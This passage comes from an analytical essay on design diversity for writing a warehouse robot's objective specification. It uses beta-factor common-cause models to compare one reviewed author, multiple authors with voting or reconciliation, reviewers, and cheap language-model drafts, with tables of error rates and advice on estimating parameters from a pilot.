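Suppose an author who receives the whole budget, including the hours for review, gets a clause wrong with probability p. If n authors split the budget equally, each gets it wrong with probability nᵃp. A fraction β of each author's error probability comes from errors that all the authors share. β originated in safety engineering, where the equivalent of a shared error is a common cause failure. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) defines this as a single failure event that affects several components or functions.

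No vote or comparison can remove an error that every text contains, so at least βnᵃp is left. Several authors can therefore do better than one only if βnᵃp is smaller than p, which means

β < n^(−a).

| Effort exponent a | Limit on β, two authors | Three authors | Four authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

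If a is 1, for example, three authors who split the budget equally each make three times as many errors as one author with the whole budget. If they share a third of those errors, they have as many errors in common as the single author makes in total.

Staying below the limit does not guarantee that several authors win, because the limit assumes that somebody removes every other error at no cost. A 2-out-of-3 vote also fails when two authors make separate errors on the same clause. It does better than one text only if

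3ᵃβ + 3 × 9ᵃ × (1 − β)² × p < 1.

With β = 0 and a = 1, this gives roughly the crossover in Sha's model. With a = 1 and p = 2%, the vote breaks even at a β of about 0.23 instead of 0.33.

A team that has some idea of β can rearrange the limit to find the value of a above which one text is certain to win, which is ln(1/β) / ln(n). For votes among the launch programs, β was about 0.05, so a would have to be at least 2.7, and tripling the effort would have to cut errors twentyfold. Engineers have observed β values from 0.07 to 0.4 in hardware, which put the threshold for three versions between 2.4 and 0.8. For the three warehouse authors, β was 0.75 under a vote and 0.12 under perfect reconciliation. One text therefore beats their vote if a is above 0.26, but it is certain to beat perfect reconciliation only if a is above 1.9. Nobody seems to have measured the value of a for people who write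 specifications.

### The warehouse robot with 120 hours

Suppose that a = 1 and β = 0.2, and that one author with 120 hours, including review, has a 2% chance of getting each of the robot's ten clauses wrong. Three authors with 40 hours each then have a 6% chance each of getting a given clause wrong. After a vote, shared errors contribute 0.2 × 6% = 1.2%, and clauses that two authors get wrong separately add another 0.7%. The total of 1.9% is only slightly below the single author's 2%. If building the vote takes 12 of the 120 hours, each author has only 36 hours and the total rises to 2.2%.

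Now suppose the team spends 30 hours on reconciliation instead. Each author has 30 hours and an error probability of 8%. Shared errors affect 1.6% of clauses, and each author makes separate errors on another 6.4%. The chance that at least one of the three authors makes a separate error on a given clause is 1 − 0.936³, or 18%. Those clauses go to the manager as disputes. If the manager rules wrongly on 10% of them, that adds 1.8%, which brings the merged text's error probability to 3.4%. If the manager rules wrongly on 2%, the total is 2.0% and the options tie.

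| Plan | Hours per author | Each author wrong | Errors left if 10% of rulings are wrong | Errors left if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewed text | 120 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Three authors, vote at no cost | 40 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Three authors, 12 hours to build the vote | 36 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Three authors, 12 hours of reconciliation | 36 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Three authors, 30 hours of reconciliation | 30 | 8.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
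| Two authors, 30 hours of reconciliation | 45 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

When three authors with 30 hours each disagree, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. A manager who is wrong 10% of the time is therefore a worse guide than the majority. Asking the manager is worth the trouble only if the manager's error rate is well below 6%.

Reconciliation takes hours away from the authors, so spending more time on it helps only if it improves the manager's rulings. With 48 hours of reconciliation, each of three authors has 24 hours and a 10% probability of error. Shared errors alone then leave a 2% probability of error, so even a manager who is never wrong can only achieve a tie.

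Two authors do better than three here because two texts are enough to expose any error that the authors do not share. In this model, a third author takes hours from the others and creates more disputes without reducing β. A real third author would sometimes avoid an error that the first two share, but that benefit has to outweigh the lost hours and extra disputes.

### Hours that every author spends learning

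So far, the model treats an author's first hour as being as useful as any other. In practice, each author first has to learn how the warehouse works. If this takes L hours and the budget is B, one author has B − L hours left for the text and each of n authors has B/n − L. The limit on β becomes

((B/n − L) / (B − L))ᵃ.

The table gives this limit for 120 hours and a = 1.

| Authors | No learning | 10 hours each | 20 hours each |
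|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.09 | none |

If each author needs 20 hours of learning, six authors would use up the whole budget before writing anything. If the team also sets aside 30 hours for reconciliation, three authors have only 10 hours each for writing, and each makes ten times as many errors as a single author. Unless learning takes very little time, a budget of this size is enough for two authors or perhaps three.

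There is little evidence on how large L is. The students in the launch experiment spent about five hours reading a six-page specification, but someone who writes a specification must get the information from the manager instead.

The manager could save time by briefing all the authors together, but a mistake in the briefing could mislead all of them. Salako and Strigini (2013) argue in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that a project can choose a middle course between complete isolation and no diversity. For instance, correcting a specification removes a likely cause of error from every version but may also pass on one person's view of the problem. They suggest that versions whose developers communicate to some extent may do better on average than fully isolated versions or a single version.

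Salako and Strigini prove a result about two teams that work in the same way under a common influence, such as a shared set of test cases. If each team instead gets its own influence, drawn separately from the same range of possibilities, the average probability that both versions fail together cannot rise, provided everything else stays the same. Replacing a shared briefing with two separate ones of equal quality meets that condition, but cancelling the briefing does not, since both specifications would probably get worse. Salako and Strigini found no general rule for whether teams should be allowed to talk to each other.

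A deadline is another common influence. Suppose an author gets a clause wrong with probability 4% when there is enough time for it and 12% when there is not, and that both are equally likely. The average is 8%, but the chance that two authors both get the clause wrong depends on who is short of time:

- If one change of deadline hurries both authors or neither, it is ½(0.04² + 0.12²) = 0.80%.
- If each author is hurried or not independently of the other, it is 0.08² = 0.64%.
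- If one author always has enough time when the other does not, it is 0.04 × 0.12 = 0.48%.

The last case suggests dividing the hours so that each author concentrates on different clauses. Both write all ten, but one spends most of the time on batteries and network contact and the other on people and fire exits. The texts are no better on average than before, but they share fewer errors. Salako and Strigini also prove the general form of this result, but caution that redistributing a team's time changes how the team works, which may cancel the benefit.

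### A third author or a second reviewer

Suppose two authors have 30 hours each, reconciling their drafts takes another 30, and 30 hours are left. The team could use the remaining hours for a third author or for a review of the merged text. Whoever reconciled the drafts has already read them closely, so the added reviewer would in effect be the second.

The two authors each have an 8% chance of error on a clause, and they make the same error on 1.6% of clauses. Suppose a third author repeats a shared error 37% of the time, as in the warehouse table of difficulties. Adding that author then cuts the errors shared by all three to 0.6% of clauses but raises the proportion of disputed clauses from 12% to 19%. A reviewer creates no disputes between drafts and can also catch the manager's wrong rulings.

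| | 10% of rulings wrong | 2% of rulings wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left by two authors and reconciliation | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors left after adding a third author | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of the remaining errors a reviewer must find to do as well | 12% | 47% |

In the model that Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted to student inspectors, a second inspection team finds about 23% of the faults the first team missed. At that rate, adding a reviewer prevents more errors than adding a third author when the manager's rulings are poor, but not when they are good. A team whose manager is hard to reach or often unsure should therefore choose the reviewer.

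The comparison may overstate the reviewer's value, because errors that two authors both made are harder than average, and reviewers probably miss more of them than of the faults that experimenters plant. On the other hand, a reviewer might do in 10 hours what takes an author 30. Giving the remaining 20 hours to the two authors would lower their error probability from 8% to 6%.

### Plans that mix the two

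The team can divide its hours unevenly among the ten clauses. Suppose the three clauses on recharging, fire exits and people in aisles are critical. Under the single-author plan, each clause gets 12 hours. A mixed plan could give the seven ordinary clauses 10 hours each, which raises their error probability from 2% to 2.4%. That leaves 50 hours for the critical clauses. Two authors could each spend 7 hours on every critical clause, leaving 8 hours for reconciliation.

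Each author then has a 3.4% chance of getting a critical clause wrong. After reconciliation, in which 10% of rulings are wrong, the chance of an error in a critical clause is 1.2%, compared with 2% under the single-author plan. The average over all ten clauses hardly changes, at 2.05%. The mixed plan is better if an error in a critical clause does at least 1.2 times as much harm as one in an ordinary clause.

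This plan can still be worthwhile if the second author has to spend time learning the warehouse, but it prevents fewer errors. If learning takes 10 of those 21 hours, the error probability on critical clauses rises from 1.2% to about 1.5%. The plan then breaks even only if an error in a critical clause is twice as harmful as an ordinary one.

Another mixed plan is one author with several reviewers who do not see each other's findings. If a is 1, an author with 60 hours makes twice as many errors as one with 120, so the reviewers must find half of them to break even. In general, they must find a share of 1 − 2^(−a), which is 29% if a is 0.5 and 75% if a is 2. Under Kantorowitz's model, three teams of final-year students would together find about 58% of planted faults, which would reduce the error probability to 1.7%. The manager also has fewer differences to settle than with extra authors,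 because separate reviewers don't produce competing texts.

Combining several of these measures may bring less than the sum of their benefits. In *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999) describe how a project manager has to choose among ways to make versions differ, such as separate languages, algorithms or test methods. Most of these measures duplicate work, need extra coordination or require staff with special skills. Each may help because it presents the problem to one team in a different form, but once two teams see the problem very differently, another measure may change nothing. Popov and his colleagues knew of no scientific basis for choosing the most cost-effective set. For the warehouse, if the second author already works from a list of possible accidents instead of the manager's list of tasks, paying for a second notation may be a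 waste.

### When drafts cost almost nothing

A language model can write another draft of the objective for very little money. The team then doesn't have to split its effort between authors, so each draft is as good as a single one would have been. This raises the limit on β to 1. Human hours become the scarce resource, and the manager's rulings are the main new source of error.

Suppose each draft gets a clause wrong with probability 8%, and β is 0.4 because the models have similar habits.

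| Drafts | Disputed clauses | Errors left if 10% of rulings are wrong | Errors left if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 22% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 63% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

The second draft halves the errors. Later drafts add disputes faster than they add information, and if the manager rules wrongly on 10% of disputes, twenty drafts leave more errors than one. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, since a manager who learns that nineteen drafts disagree with the twentieth will usually rule correctly. But a team that automatically discards the draft that disagrees with the rest will sometimes discard the only correct one. A vote would have discarded Author B's correct clause on recharging, for example.

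Vouk and McAllister give a similar warning about testing programs against each other. If no fault makes all the versions give the same wrong answer, each version after about the fourth adds rapidly less to the chance of detecting a failure. If there is such a fault, adding more versions that share it does not help either.

If two versions disagree with probability P on each random test case, T cases reveal a disagreement with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᵀ. For example, if two reward functions lead to different behaviour on one run in 200, about 600 simulated runs give a 95% chance of finding a difference. A computer can do that overnight, so finding disagreements may soon take as little effort as writing the drafts.

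β is the number to worry about when choosing which models should write the drafts. Nogueira and colleagues found that β is hard to judge from the text of the programs. On a scale where identical code scores 1, C++ programs scored 0.76 on average when the same model had written both and 0.55 when different models had. Yet even programs by different models often failed together.

Three versions written by GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would have brought, compared with 27% for three versions by one model. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before using a group, because no combination in their study beat it. They consider their contest problems a best case for independence, since the tasks were short and clearly stated. Writing a specification from a manager's remarks is a longer and less clearly stated task, so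 β may well be higher. Shape of Code suggests that vendors might only have to make their models' mistakes uncorrelated, instead of making the models as reliable as compilers.

A free draft from a model may be most useful alongside a human author's text. Suppose a person writes the objective in 90 hours, with an error probability of 2.7%, and reconciling it with the model's draft takes another 30 hours. The draft is wrong on 8% of clauses and repeats 40% of the person's errors. The merged text has an error probability of 1.9% if 10% of the rulings on disagreements are wrong, and 1.2% if 2% are wrong. Two human authors with 45 hours each achieve the same figures, even though the model's draft has three times the error rate of the person's text. The person should finish writing before opening the draft, because seeing it earlier could influence what they write and raise β.

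### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

A team could try to measure a, β and the quality of its rulings before it divides the budget. It needs clauses for which it already knows the right answer, for example from finished projects in which the customer eventually settled every dispute. The pilot could have four parts:

- Authors write one set of clauses with the full time and a similar set with a third of the time. If the hurried texts contain r times as many errors, a = ln(r) / ln(3).
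- Two hurried authors write the same clauses without talking. The share of the first author's errors that the second repeats is an estimate of β for pairs.
- Reviewers read a text with planted errors. The share they find is their yield, and a comparison of their lists shows how much a second reviewer adds.
- The manager receives pairs of conflicting clauses, one of them planted and known to be wrong. The share of wrong choices is the rate of wrong rulings.

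The second step uses texts by hurried authors because those are the ones the team would combine. β may be different for texts that took three times as long to write.

A small pilot gives a very uncertain estimate of a. Suppose authors make 4 errors in 100 clauses with the full time and 12 in another 100 with a third of it. The estimate of a is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2. If a is 0, splitting the budget among three authors doesn't raise each author's error rate, and if a is 2, it multiplies that rate by nine.

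β is no easier. If a second author also makes 12 errors and shares 3 of them with the first, the estimate is 0.25, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.57. That range includes the limit of 0.33 for three authors. It is even possible that the authors' errors are independent, since chance alone would produce an overlap of three or more in 16% of such pilots. To estimate a β of 0.25 to within 0.1 either way, the team would need about 72 errors by the first author, or 600 clauses at this error rate.

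Shape of Code warns that the usual approximate interval, which Knight and Leveson used, works badly when a probability is close to zero. It recommends the exact binomial method, which common statistics software provides. With one shared error out of 12, the approximate interval for β runs from −0.07 to 0.24, although a probability cannot be negative. The exact interval runs from 0.002 to 0.38.

Small tests of reviewers and managers also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers find 7 of 20 planted errors, the share of all errors they would find could be from 15% to 59%. If a manager makes one wrong choice in 20, the true error rate could be from 0.1% to 25%. That range is too wide to distinguish 2% from 10%, a difference that was decisive in the robot example.

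A pilot would also take far more time than the project it is meant to guide. At the robot's rate of 12 hours per clause, writing 100 clauses with the full time takes 1,200 hours. Only an organisation that writes many specifications could justify that effort, and it might do better to collect the same data from its ordinary work.

Popov and colleagues compare ways of gathering evidence about measures that are supposed to make versions differ. The most direct way would be to compare the reliability of many complete pairs, but there are too few real pairs, and experiments are usually limited to toy programs. Measuring the difficulty of every case would need even more data. They consider it more practical to record which kinds of fault each way of working produces, since developers already have experience of that. For every error found in a clause, a team could note whether the author left out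 a case, misread a word such as "until", or was wrong about the warehouse. If the records show that two authors tend to make the same kinds of error, β is probably high.

When nobody can measure how dependent the versions are, Littlewood thinks claims about safety-critical systems should rest only on conservative assumptions. For a claim that relies on several authors, this means using a β near the top of the plausible range. A team that only wants to choose the better plan can use its best estimate, then vary the inputs to see whether the choice changes.

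### Which assumptions change the answer

The next table does this for the robot, assuming three authors and a vote that uses none of the budget. A single reviewed text has a 2% probability of error in every case.

| Effort exponent a | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.3% |

For every β in the table, the vote wins if a is 0.5 and loses if a is 1.5. β affects which method wins only when a is close to 1. The model also assumes that β stays constant as effort changes, which may well be wrong. Hurried authors might make more individual slips, which would lower β, or they might all choose the obvious reading of a clause, which would raise it.

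Equal skill among the authors is another simplifying assumption. Suppose one of the three makes half as many errors as each of the others in the same time. If the manager knows who it is, that author should get the whole budget, which lowers the error probability to 1%. A vote among the three gives about 1.2%, assuming that they share a fifth of the best author's errors. If the manager has to choose one author at random, the error probability averages 1.7%, so the vote is safer.

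Popov and colleagues note that when one programming language produces better programs than another, a team needs much more information to decide whether to mix the two. In Scott and McAllister's cost model, three was no longer always the cheapest number of versions once the parts had different cost parameters.

The two plans come out about even if all errors do equal harm, but they leave different kinds of error. The single author's 2% is made up of 0.4% misreadings that most authors would share and 1.6% individual slips. Three authors with 30 hours of reconciliation and 2% wrong rulings also end up at about 2%, but that is made up of 1.6% shared misreadings and 0.4% wrong rulings. If a shared misreading does twice as much harm as any other error, the harm is 2 × 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.4 from one author and 2 × 1.6 + 0.4 = 3.6 from three. If it does half as much harm, the figures are 1.8 and 1.2,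 so three authors are better.

Salako points out that the models of shared error also work when one counts only the critical cases. A team mainly concerned about injuries could therefore estimate p and β for only the clauses on aisles and fire exits, though it would have even fewer errors to work from.
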